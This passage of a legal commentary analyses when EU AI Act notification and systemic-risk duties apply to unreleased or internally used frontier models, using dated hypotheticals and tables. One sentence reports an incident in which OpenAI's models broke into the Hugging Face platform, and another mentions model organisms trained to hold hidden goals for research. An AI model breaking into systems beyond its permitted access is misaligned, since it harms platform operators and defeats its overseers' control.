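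The same goes for safeguards that a provider has only planned. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does nothing if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it. Accepting such arguments would also be circular, because if a promise of strong safeguards took a model out of the category, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to keep them in place.

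### What happens while the Commission decides, and afterwards

Article 52 sets no time limit for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision for comment and gives it access to the file, subject to other parties' confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

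Arguing against classification does not suspend any of the provider's duties. The rules for models with systemic risk apply from the time the model meets the condition, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, those rules stop applying only when the provider hears of the decision. A provider that puts off its risk assessment because it expects to win is therefore in breach while it waits for the decision, even if the Commission accepts its arguments.

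Early notice can shorten that period. In the dated example, six weeks pass between the notification deadline and the day the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepted the company's arguments within those six weeks, the company might never have to start the work that Article 55 requires.

It is less clear when that work has to begin. In its account of the procedure, the European Commission says the duties start when the model meets the condition, which in the example seems to mean 8 March. But it also says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the model's whole lifecycle, which here starts on 22 February. A cautious company would use the earlier date, and the two-week difference matters little because the risk assessment continues for as long as the model is in use.

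Article 52(2) requires the provider to present its arguments against classification with the notification, when it may have only forecasts to support them. In practice, the European Commission may consider information that arrives later, such as test results from the finished model, and its decision can allow for uncertainty by setting conditions for a future reassessment. A company therefore does not need to delay the notification until it has better evidence, and Article 52(1) would not allow it to.

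If the European Commission accepts a provider's arguments, it will still require the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that they will. Suppose the Commission accepts the translation company's arguments, and a year later the company plans a round of training that should make the model nearly as good at coding as the leading ones. The company would have to notify again once it knew to expect this, without waiting for the new scores. It would also have to notify again if it discovered that the information it originally gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model separately.

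A provider whose arguments against classification are rejected has fewer options. Article 52(5) lets providers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). It does not mention models classified because they crossed the computation threshold. A provider with a good case should therefore make it in full in the first notice.

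## Deciding whether a model kept inside the company has been placed on the market

The company in the dated example planned to release its model in the EU. A company with no such plan may still place its model on the market without announcing anything and, on some readings of the Act, without letting any outsider use it. If it has done so, it is clearly a provider and must meet the duties in Articles 53 to 55 as well as give the notice.

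The Guidelines add nine examples to the definition of placing on the market in Article 3(9) and (10). They refer readers to the 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Blue Guide* for the general meaning of the term. The *Blue Guide* is a handbook on EU product law that covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It is not binding and is older than the AI Act, but the law firm Cooley (2022) says the authorities that check products rely on it heavily.

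### Supply to outsiders

Eight of the European Commission's nine examples of placing a model on the market involve people outside the company. They cover the routes in recital 97, such as APIs and downloads, and add cloud services. Building the model into a website chatbot or a mobile app also counts, even though users see only the product. So does copying the model onto a customer's own servers. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying a confidential copy to one bank is enough.

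Under the Blue Guide, placing a product on the market requires a written or verbal offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. The product's manufacture must also be complete, so a company that signs up customers while its model is still in training has not yet placed the model on the market.

An offer matters more once the model is finished, because the European Commission counts any offer that could lead to the actual supply of an existing product, including an advertising campaign, as making that product available. A company that opens orders to European customers and cancels the launch a week later may therefore have placed the model on the market. It would have a defence if it had accepted no orders, because the Commission's Blue Guide dates the placing on the market from the confirmed order for goods that EU customers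 buy directly from abroad.

An online offer also has to target the EU. Relevant signs include the languages and payment options offered and where the seller delivers. Being able to open the website from the EU is not enough. An American API whose sign-up page loads in Madrid but rejects European billing addresses is probably not on the EU market.

### Testers, partners and demonstrations

The European Commission does not regard goods in a manufacturer's warehouse as placed on the market. A model that a company trains, tests and then leaves unused on its own servers resembles those goods, so the same reasoning covers this simplest kind of unreleased model.

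The Blue Guide also excludes products that a manufacturer hands over for testing or validation while they are "still in the stage of manufacture". Suppose a developer pays a security firm in Berlin to attack an unfinished model and report what goes wrong. The firm has access only to help finish the model, so the exclusion should apply. If the developer instead gives a software company early access so that it can find flaws in its own products, the software company is using the model much as a customer would. The exclusion should not apply then, even if the access is free, only five companies have it, or the developer calls it a preview.

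Beta tests are harder to classify. Two hundred companies might use a nearly finished model in their daily work and send back comments. If they may use the output in their own business, it seems better to treat the model as supplied for use. The developer could argue that the model is still in manufacture because training continues, but developers also keep training models that they have been selling for months, so on that argument no model would ever finish manufacture.

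Demonstrating a product at a trade fair does not count as placing it on the market if the exhibitor keeps it under controlled conditions. The Guide's footnotes mention expert operators, limits on contact with the public and a visible sign that the product is not yet for sale. A developer can therefore demonstrate an unreleased model on stage under such conditions, but the exemption would not cover handing out access codes to the audience.

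### Release only outside the EU

A model that a company sells only abroad can reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a Californian developer licenses its model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into a legal research tool and sells the tool in France. The European Commission then regards the model as placed on the EU market as soon as the tool enters that market, and it treats the Californian developer as the model's provider.

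The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If the Canadian firm then sells the tool in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model and takes on the duties. The Commission's stated aim is for every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

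Sales abroad don't count as placing a model on the EU market unless the model comes back into the EU as part of a foreign product. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that makes goods in the EU for export has not placed them on the EU market. The same applies to a developer in Paris that offers its model only in Japan, at least until its own staff in Paris start using the model.

### Internal use under recital 97

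The European Commission's ninth example is a model that a company uses for its own internal processes. Such a model counts as placed on the market if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. This example comes from recital 97, reproduced in full in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. Three consecutive sentences of the recital matter here:

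1. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
2. The duties for models do not apply "in any case" where a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
3. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do.

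The recital does not state how its last sentence relates to the exemption before it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats that sentence as a limit, so internal use is exempt only if the process is not essential to outsiders, people's rights are unaffected and the model has no systemic risk. On that view, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies only if the Commission has accepted that it presents no systemic risk.

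The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a later version of the same answers, still included the third condition in spring 2025. The Guidelines of July 2025 omit it. The August 2026 version of the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act Service Desk does not address internal use of general-purpose models, so it does not resolve the conflict.

The 2024 reading fits the recital better. A model that a company sells is already subject to the Act, so saying that systemic-risk models are "always" covered adds something only if it overrides an exemption, and the exemption for internal use comes immediately before that sentence. A company could reply that "relevant obligations" means only those that apply to the model anyway, or that the sentence overrides other exemptions, such as the one for open-source models. Both replies are possible, but under either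 one the word "always" adds little.

The Guidelines also do not clearly abandon the third condition. The Commission presents its nine examples as "insights" rather than a complete list. A few paragraphs later, it repeats the sentence about building a model into one's own system without mentioning any exemption for internal use. Still, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a company that relied on the two conditions in good faith would have a respectable argument against a fine, though it would be unwise to count on that argument succeeding.

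The two remaining conditions are vague too. The Commission does not define "essential". A model that screens every answer of a public chatbot for dangerous content is probably essential to the chatbot, because the company could not safely run the chatbot without it, while a model that summarises meetings for the finance department is not. Models that make a company's work faster without being strictly necessary fall between these two cases. A model more obviously affects people's rights when it ranks job applicants or monitors employees than when it corrects code.

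### Two routes from internal use to the market

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter for a legal commentary on the Act, provides the most detailed analysis of the question. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised an earlier version in December 2025 and noted that some uncertainty remained about general-purpose models. Pistillo still calls the matter open in the May 2026 revision, but sets out two ways internal use could bring a model within the Act.

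The first is a wide reading of "placing on the market". Article 3(10) covers supply for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", but the Act does not define commercial activity. Pistillo borrows a meaning from the Blue Guide, where the term covers providing goods in a business-related context, and from the EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, where it extends to goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it lets its own staff in the EU use it for work.

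Pistillo doubts that this is the natural reading, and points out that it would erase most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The wording also differs, since putting into service concerns use "in the Union" while making available concerns use "on the Union market".

The two borrowed texts raise further problems. The same section of the Blue Guide that explains commercial activity also requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons, which a company cannot make with itself. The Guide then excludes products made for one's own use, unless the law in question covers them. Some EU laws do, including the rules on machinery and on explosives for civil uses. The deforestation regulation likewise expressly mentions use in the trader's own business. This suggests that EU lawmakers say so explicitly when they want a market rule to cover a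 company's own use, and they did not do so for general-purpose models.

Cooley noticed that one of the examples added to the Blue Guide in 2022 seems to treat a manufacturer that supplies its products to its own employees as placing them on the market. That would favor the wide reading, but it conflicts with the exclusion for own use, which the Commission kept in the same edition. A single example is weak support for extending the Act to every model that a company uses at work.

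Pistillo finds the second route more persuasive. It goes through the AI system built around the model:

1. Engineers can do little with bare model weights. To make a model useful, the company connects it to an interface, computing power, its own code and other tools, and the result is an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If the company built the system for its own staff, that is its intended purpose.
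3. Under recital 97, a model that its provider has built into such a system counts as placed on the market.

On this argument, a model stays outside the Act only if nobody has connected it to anything, and few companies would leave an expensive model unconnected. The argument also avoids the difficulty over own use, because Article 3(11) expressly mentions own use.

The argument's weak point is its final step, which rests on recital 97. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo speculates that lawmakers saw no need to add "putting into service" for models because the recital already covered it. A company would answer that they left it out on purpose. EU courts do not let a recital depart from the articles, as Pistillo notes when discussing a different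 recital. A court would therefore have to decide whether recital 97 explains what "making available" means or adds a case that the definition leaves out.

A company that successfully argues it has not placed its model on the market does not need the exemption for purely internal processes. If the argument fails, the company will turn to the exemption, and the third condition will determine whether a model with systemic risk qualifies. Pistillo mentions the exemption only in a footnote, but it may matter more than anything else in the recital for an unreleased frontier model.

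Pistillo also argues that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest ones. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because the systems could remain covered even if the models inside them were not. But the European Commission explains that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories face no requirements, and it once expected about 85% of systems to be in that position. An internal coding assistant would normally be one of them. Unless the rules for models apply, the Act would therefore impose very few duties on a company that uses a frontier model in-house.

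Other commentators are similarly divided. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying argues that the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together mean Chapter V applies only once a model is released. Zhang calls this a structural gap but accepts that there is room for interpretation. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), Andrš warns that companies can't assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". Both wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in that incident.

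### The exception for scientific research

A company whose arguments fail on both the system route and the internal-use exemption may try Article 2(6), which excludes AI models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Many AI companies describe their internal work as research, so this exception may at first seem to apply.

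Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" confine it to models that a company builds and uses only for research. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Any other system remains subject to the Act even if researchers use it. A general-purpose model that writes code and also helps the legal department clearly does not qualify for the exemption.

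The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or further develops a substance, and can run at full factory scale. The comparison gives two criteria for distinguishing them, scale and purpose.

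Applied to AI, these criteria would exempt "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, to study it. They would probably also exempt small models trained to find out how neural networks work internally. Work on using chips more efficiently, or on training methods that repair weaknesses in current products, would count as product-oriented.

Neither criterion is easy to apply. Some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and EU data protection law has a broad concept of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is hard to judge because a general discovery about learning may become the basis of a later product. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when a company builds a system purely for science around a model it trained for general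 use. Pistillo suggests that the word "or" in "AI systems or AI models" might allow the company to exempt one without the other.

The exception for scientific research will rarely help with models above 10^25 FLOP. In spring 2025 the European Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. A company could spend that much on a model it uses only for scientific experiments. It could then fairly argue that the model's purpose qualifies, though its argument on scale would be weaker. But it would lose the exception once its engineers began using the same model to build products. A separate rule, Article 2(8), covers research on a model before it reaches the market and is not limited to science.

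### A coding model in California and in Dublin

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a separate large pre-training run, so the model is not a version of anything already on sale. The company builds it into a tool that reads the company's code, writes changes and runs tests. Only the company's engineers use the tool, and they use it to work on a chatbot that runs on a different model and has many customers in the EU.

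At first all the engineers are in California. Under Article 3(11), the company has put the tool into service only if it supplied the tool for its own use "in the Union". It has not done so, and the system route fails at the second step. The wide reading probably fails too, since it still requires use on the EU market. Pistillo leaves open how courts will interpret both phrases, but a court would have to read them very generously to find use in the EU when every user is in California.

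One remaining worry is the ninth example in the Guidelines. It limits the condition about people's rights to people "in the Union", but gives no location for processes that are essential to a product. Someone could therefore argue that the coding model is on the EU market, wherever the engineers are, because it is essential to a chatbot with European customers. This argument seems weak. The engineers could write the chatbot's software without the model, only more slowly, and non-binding guidelines cannot remove the requirement in Article 3(9) that the company make the model available on the EU market. The argument would be stronger if the model worked inside the product, for instance by checking each reply before European customers saw it.

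The other worry is Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to AI systems outside the EU whose output people use in the EU. Code from the tool ends up in a chatbot that Europeans use every day. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says it is unclear where intended use in the EU ends and incidental downstream use begins, and sees an open-ended risk for foreign providers. But Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. It might bring the coding tool within the Act, with few duties, if any, but it would not by itself put the tool into service in the EU. The model inside would therefore still not count as placed on the market.

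Now suppose the company gives 40 engineers in Dublin access to the same tool. The model stays on servers in California, but people are now using the tool in the EU. Pistillo gives staff in EU offices as an example of own use in the Union. The result now depends on which reading is right:

| Reading | California only | With Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own use is not placing on the market (Blue Guide) | Not placed | Not placed, if one company employs everyone |
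| Use in the company's own business counts (Pistillo's wide reading) | Probably not placed | Placed |
| System route, with no exemption for systemic-risk models (Commission's answers of 2024 and 2025) | Not placed | Placed |
| System route, with the two conditions in the Guidelines | Probably not placed | Placed only if the tool is essential to the chatbot or affects people's rights |

The company's structure may also matter. Large American companies often employ their Irish staff through an Irish subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. If the parent gives the subsidiary the right to use the model, that is an agreement between two legal persons, and the Blue Guide's exclusion for own use becomes much harder to invoke. Neither the Guide nor the Guidelines deal with transfers within a group of companies, but the Commission would have a simpler case against a subsidiary in Dublin than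 against a branch office there, because the case would not depend on recital 97.

The Dublin company should assume that it has placed the model on the market. Three of the four readings can lead to that conclusion, and the one it would most like to rely on, the two conditions in the Guidelines, does not account for the recital's sentence about systemic risk. The model would count as placed on the market from the day the Dublin engineers first got access. Article 54 requires a company from outside the EU to appoint its representative before that day, so the company needs to decide on the legal position before it gives the engineers access to the tool.

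The company could instead keep the tool out of the EU. Leaving the Dublin office off the list of users would not be enough, because Article 3(11) sets no minimum number of users or length of use. On a literal reading, an engineer from California who logs in from Lisbon for a week is using the system in the EU. Such a brief visit is unlikely to interest the Commission, but a company that relies on this approach should block access from the EU by default and keep a record of exceptions. The position is less clear if the engineers stay in California and the company runs the model in an Irish data centre, because the Act does not specify whether the location of the users or of the computation determines where the use occurs.

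## Judging whether the duty holds when no release follows

Some models are not on the EU market on any reading of the law, because nobody outside the company has access to them, nobody in the EU uses them, and no product on sale there depends on them. Article 52(1) still requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission of a model that crosses the threshold, so a developer whose unreleased model crosses it has to work out whether the developer is a provider.

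There are three ways to read the article. On a release-only reading, the duty begins when the company places the model on the EU market. On a plan-based reading, the duty also binds a company that is preparing a model for release in the EU. On a universal reading, the duty binds any developer that knows its model will cross the threshold, whatever it plans to do with the model.

The plan-based reading seems the best of these, because it gives effect to both the early deadline and the market condition in the definition of provider. But the text of Article 52(1) does not settle the matter, and other readings are reasonable. Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions in this field "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

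### No duty before release

The release-only reading relies on the condition in Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(3) that a provider places its model on the market. Article 3(3) uses the present tense ("and places it on the market"), so on this reading a company that has released nothing is not yet a provider. It would become one on the day of release, and Article 52(1) could not bind it any earlier.

Article 2(8) supports the view that the duty does not hold without a release. In the text published by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25, as reproduced on the independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that this exclusion covers product-oriented research, so a company keeps it even when its aim is commercial. Apollo Research concluded from Article 2(8) that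 planning, pre-training and post-training fall outside the Act if they come before deployment. Zhang Ying argues that Chapter V applies only once a model is released, which leads to the same result.

Pistillo is more cautious in the 2026 chapter, writing that work before deployment "arguably" falls outside the Act but that it is unclear which work is excluded. Developers experiment with architectures and datasets, pre-train a base model, then improve it through fine-tuning and safety training. The exclusion might cover all of these stages or only some. Pistillo also cites a 2024 commentary by Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, who find it "difficult to assess" when research and development come within the Act.

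The wording of Article 2(8) leaves some room for a duty to notify. It excludes an *activity*, whereas Article 2(6), the exception for scientific research, excludes "AI systems or AI models". One could argue that Article 2(8) stops the Act from regulating how a company trains a model but not from requiring the company to report the model's size. The distinction is weak, since the reported figure describes only the training, but it would let a court apply both Article 2(8) and the duty to notify.

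Another argument for the release-only reading comes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model in training counts as one used for development, it is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model. Article 51 classifies only general-purpose AI models, so the notification duty in Article 52(1) would not apply until release.

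Reading the exclusion for research, development and prototyping to cover every model before release would keep all frontier models outside Chapter V throughout their training, even though Article 55 expressly covers risks from "development". It makes more sense to read the exclusion as covering only experiments and prototypes, such as a small model that a company trains to test a new architecture. Recital 97 slightly supports this narrower reading because it refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but a company could reply that development is all it does with any model before release.

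The exclusion could also be read to cover a finished model that engineers use to develop other things, since an unreleased coding model is literally "used for" development. Pistillo lists Article 3(63) among the arguments for leaving internal models outside the Act. On that reading of the exclusion, the words "sole purpose" in the recital would matter more, because a company would lose the exclusion once its lawyers or sales staff also began using the model.

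The main problem with the release-only reading is that the words "will be met" would rarely apply. They would cover a company that already sells a model and plans further training that will take it over the threshold. That can happen, but recital 112 is about companies that can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the notice is meant to help the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market", which a notice sent two weeks after release cannot do.

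The Act also uses the word "provider" for companies that have not released anything. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative before they place a model on the market. If a company became a provider only on release, this duty would not apply to it until the deadline had passed.

Article 52's omission of the term "prospective providers" is weak evidence for the release-only reading. Lawmakers had this term for companies that have not yet released anything, and used it in Article 3(55), which defines regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies test AI systems. But they also left it out of Article 54, where the duty plainly comes before release.

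### A duty that depends on a plan to release in the EU

The European Commission gave its most direct answer in the spring 2025 version of its questions and answers. Asked whether the obligations apply during development, it first quotes Article 2(8) as the general rule, then says that certain obligations still concern the development of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". Its first example is the duty to notify.

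On this view, a company already counts as a provider while it is preparing to place a model on the market. This gives the early deadline a purpose, keeps the EU market as the link between the company and the Act, and gives "provider" the same meaning in Articles 52 and 54. However, it requires an exception that does not appear in Article 2(8). The European Commission supports the exception by citing recital 112 and the wording of Articles 52(1) and 55(1)(b), but it names no rule for deciding which article prevails. A court could treat Article 52 as the more specific rule, which is a common way to resolve such conflicts, but some doubt remains. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the legal publisher LexisNexis, lists the Act's relevance during development among the main sources of uncertainty for companies.

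The European Commission's July 2025 Guidelines contain similar language. In paragraph 115, which sets the deadline for the first notices, the Commission refers to training "with a view to placing" a model on the market. It uses almost the same phrase in paragraph 113, where it invites companies that foresee difficulties to contact the AI Office.

These two paragraphs are weaker evidence than they look, because both deal with the transition to the new rules. The Commission may have used "with a view to placing" only to separate new models from those already on the market, which have until August 2027 to comply. The Guidelines explain the ordinary duty in paragraph 31, which tells providers to estimate their computation and notify the Commission, and does not mention a planned release.

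The questions and answers discuss the development phase in general, so they do not have this weakness. But they predate the Guidelines, and in them the Commission promised "further clarifications on this question". The Guidelines explain when to estimate and notify, but they do not return to Article 2(8) or say what happens if a company has no plan to release the model.

The harder objection is to making the duty depend on the developer's intentions. Under Article 52(1), it depends on whether a model meets the condition and when that becomes known. If it also depended on a plan to release the model, two companies could carry out identical training runs and only the one whose board papers mention a European launch would have to notify. The company writes those papers, and outsiders cannot see them. A developer could describe every run as internal, then claim to have decided on a release only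 a few weeks before launch.

Intention can still be proved, and the Act relies on it elsewhere. Article 3(12) defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use that its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A court could judge a release plan in the same way, from product roadmaps, talks with European customers or the revenue forecast that justified the cost of the training run. A company that sold its last five models in the EU would struggle to show that it built the sixth only for its own use. In practice, however, the Commission has to know about the model before it can ask for any of these documents.

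Many companies may train and test a model before deciding whether to sell it. If the duty required a firm decision to release, a company could avoid early notice by putting off that decision until training was over. It seems better to ask whether the company is working towards an EU release as a real possibility. Under that standard, a company with a European business and an undecided board should notify, but one that plans to sell only in the United States need not unless its plans change.

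### A duty for every model that will cross the threshold

Taken alone, Article 52(1) supports the universal reading quite well. It applies "where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", and nothing in it refers to the market except the word "provider". Its last sentence lets the Commission designate a model "of which it has not been notified", without requiring that the model be on the market. Recital 112 also fits this reading, because a company knows how much computing power it has reserved whether or not it intends to sell the result. An unreleased model can also still cause harm if someone steals it.

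The phrase "when developing a model with systemic risk" in the European Commission's general FAQ offers some support for the universal reading. But the same page also refers to models "to be placed on the EU market" and limits the duties to "providers placing such a model on the Union market". "When developing" therefore probably describes when a provider has to notify, without settling who counts as a provider. The phrase is stronger evidence against the release-only reading than for the universal one.

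The law firm Steptoe advises providers to estimate their computation before a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. It does not limit this advice to models that will be released. But it explains "provider" in terms of placing a model on the EU market, so its advice supports early notice but does not show that developers who never place a model on that market must notify.

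The universal reading covers a company that will never release its model only if the market condition in Article 3(3) applies solely to those who commission a model from someone else. Even if the grammar allows this, the separate market condition in Article 2(1)(a) is still an obstacle to applying the duty.

Applying the duty to unreleased models also raises a territorial problem. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model comes under the Act by placing the model on the EU market. Without that condition, a laboratory in Shenzhen with no staff, customers or servers in Europe would have to report its training plans to the European Commission. The duty could not easily be limited to European developers, since Article 2(1)(a) applies regardless of where a provider is based. If lawmakers had wanted such a far-reaching duty, they would presumably have stated it explicitly.

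Recital 113 is also slightly hard to reconcile with a universal duty. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission can designate a qualifying model that "had either not been known" or that the relevant provider "has failed to notify". This suggests the Commission could discover a qualifying model without anyone having broken the duty to notify. The wording is only weak evidence, however, because it could equally describe a developer that did not realise how capable its model was.

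The universal reading would be the most useful for the AI Office, which would learn about models that companies keep to themselves. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a company fined by the Commission for not reporting a model it never meant to release could rely on the definition of provider, Article 2(1)(a) and Article 2(8), and on the Commission's own phrase "intended for" the market.

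### The readings applied to five situations

The table uses the earlier example of the company that commits 20,000 chips on 11 January 2027 to a training run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Training starts on 22 February and crosses the threshold on 8 March. In the first three rows, the company plans to release the model in the EU until it cancels the project. In the last two, it has no such plan at the start and uses the model only in California, in ways that do not place it on the EU market.

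| What the company does | Release-only reading | Plan-based reading | Universal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels on 1 February, before training | No notice | Notice due by 25 January | Notice due by 25 January |
| Cancels on 2 March, at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No notice | Notice due by 25 January | Notice due by 25 January |
| Cancels on 22 March, at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | No notice | Notice due by 25 January | Notice due by 25 January |
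| Keeps the model for internal use throughout | No notice | No notice | Notice due by 25 January |
| Starts with internal use, then decides on 1 July to release in the EU on 1 September | Notice due by 15 September | Notice due by 15 July | Notice due by 25 January |

The three cancellations give the same result because the company's forecast starts the notification period. By 1 February the deadline has passed, and cancelling the project does not excuse missing it. If the company had cancelled on 18 January, a week into the period, it would no longer have known that the model would cross the threshold, and it could reasonably have not notified the Commission. The Commission might object that the company should have notified it "without delay" during that week, but it would gain little by pursuing this.

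A company that cancels before training can also argue that there is no model to notify. Article 52(1) begins "Where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", and on 1 February the company has only reserved chips. Even on the Commission's account, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, so the duty to notify before that run depends heavily on the Guidelines. The argument is much weaker by 2 March, when a partly trained model exists.

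The company that stops at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP should have notified because it planned to pass the 10^25 threshold. A company that always planned to stop at 8 × 10^24 would owe no notice on any reading of the Act, even if the two ended up with identical models.

If a company crosses the threshold unexpectedly and then cancels the model, the plan-based and universal readings can lead to different results. Suppose it forecast 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, its logged compute passes 10^25 on 8 March, and it abandons the model two days later. On the universal reading, it must notify by 22 March because the model has met the condition. On the plan-based reading, the duty has probably lapsed because the company no longer plans to release anything. That argument is untested and the notice is short, so the company would do better to send it.

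The readings differ most on internal use. A Californian company that never meant to release its model in the EU has good grounds for not notifying, as long as the facts stay the same. If it gives engineers in Dublin access, it may have placed the model on the market, in which case it would have to notify even under the release-only reading. The company should record its reasons for not notifying when it plans the training run, because a memo written after the Commission starts asking questions will be less convincing.

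Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Pistillo reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. If the notification duty covers only released models, the Commission might not learn of such a model until the public does.

The deadline in Article 52(1) does not fit a change of plan very well. The two weeks run from when the company knows that the model will cross the threshold, and the company in the last row has known that since January. Read literally, Article 52(1) would make its notice more than five months late on the day it decided to release. On the plan-based reading, the company had no duty to notify before that decision, so the two weeks should start then. But if staff had been preparing a European launch since May, the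 Commission could dispute that date by arguing that the company already intended to enter the EU market by then.

Most developers can avoid these arguments by notifying whenever an EU release is a real possibility. Article 52 does not make the notice a promise to release the model, and the company can use the notice to state that it does not accept that it is a provider. The main drawback is that the Commission learns about a confidential project. That may be a good reason not to notify for a company with no European plans, but it is a poor one for a company that expects to sell the model in the EU within a year.

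### What happens to a notice when the company cancels the model

Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines contain a procedure for withdrawing a notice or require a company to report that it has cancelled a model. Article 3(17) defines "withdrawal" only as keeping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

The existing procedures do not settle what a provider must do after cancelling a model. The reassessment in Article 52(5) is for models that the Commission has designated. The duty to notify again applies only if the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments against classification, and either the facts behind that decision change substantially or the information behind it turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The second notice lets the Commission reconsider whether the model should stay outside the systemic-risk category, and a cancellation,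 though it changes the facts, gives the Commission no reason to bring the model in. A provider that cancels a model after such a decision therefore probably does not have to notify again. However, the Commission refers to a change in "any of the facts", and a short letter would remove the doubt.

Under the Guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk category when it meets the condition, so a notice alone does not classify it. If the company stops training at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model has not crossed the threshold, and the notice was a forecast that did not come true. The company has nothing to undo, and the duties in Article 55 never begin unless the model turns out to have high-impact capabilities anyway.

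If the company stops at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the partly trained model has high-impact capabilities, and no rule removes the model from the category just because its developer has lost interest in it. On the plan-based reading, the company's duties should end when it gives up any plan to release the model in the EU, because it is no longer going to become a provider. On the universal reading, they would continue for as long as the company keeps the weights. Deleting every copy should end the duties on either reading, since there would be no model left to assess or protect.

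A half-finished model may also be much less capable than its computation suggests, and the company could argue that the model is not among the most advanced. But Article 52(2) provides for such arguments to accompany the notice, which the company sent in January, so it would have to rely on the Commission's willingness to consider later information. If the company did include arguments in January and the Commission has not yet decided on them, the company has a practical reason to report the cancellation, because the Commission may otherwise spend months on a decision about an abandoned model.

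Another reason is that Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A model that never met the condition does not belong on the list, but one that a company abandoned after crossing the threshold might, and competitors could learn from the entry about a project that the company never announced. The company can ask the Commission to leave the model out on grounds of confidentiality, but only if the Commission knows that the project was secret and has ended.

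The notification system is also less useful to the AI Office because companies have no duty to report cancellations. Without updates, the office cannot tell a delayed model from an abandoned one. A company that cancels a model can write to the office, but it should first check whether the current instructions for EU SEND, the filing channel, provide a way to send updates. A useful letter would identify the original notice, give the cancellation date and the computation used so far, and state whether the company has kept the weights.

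Suppose the company stops training at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in March, keeps the weights, and decides in October to revive the project by training them further, to a total of 2 × 10^25. This is probably still the same model, so the January notice arguably covers it. But if the company has told the AI Office that it abandoned the model, it should send a new notice within two weeks of the October decision. If it instead restarts training from scratch, the result is a new model that the January notice does not cover.

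## What the Code of Practice requires when a model is dropped before release

Some commitments under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can still apply to a model after a signatory cancels it. These come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories assess a model's risks during development, but they owe the AI Office a report on those risks only when they release the model. The AI Office may therefore never see the test results for a model that a signatory drops.

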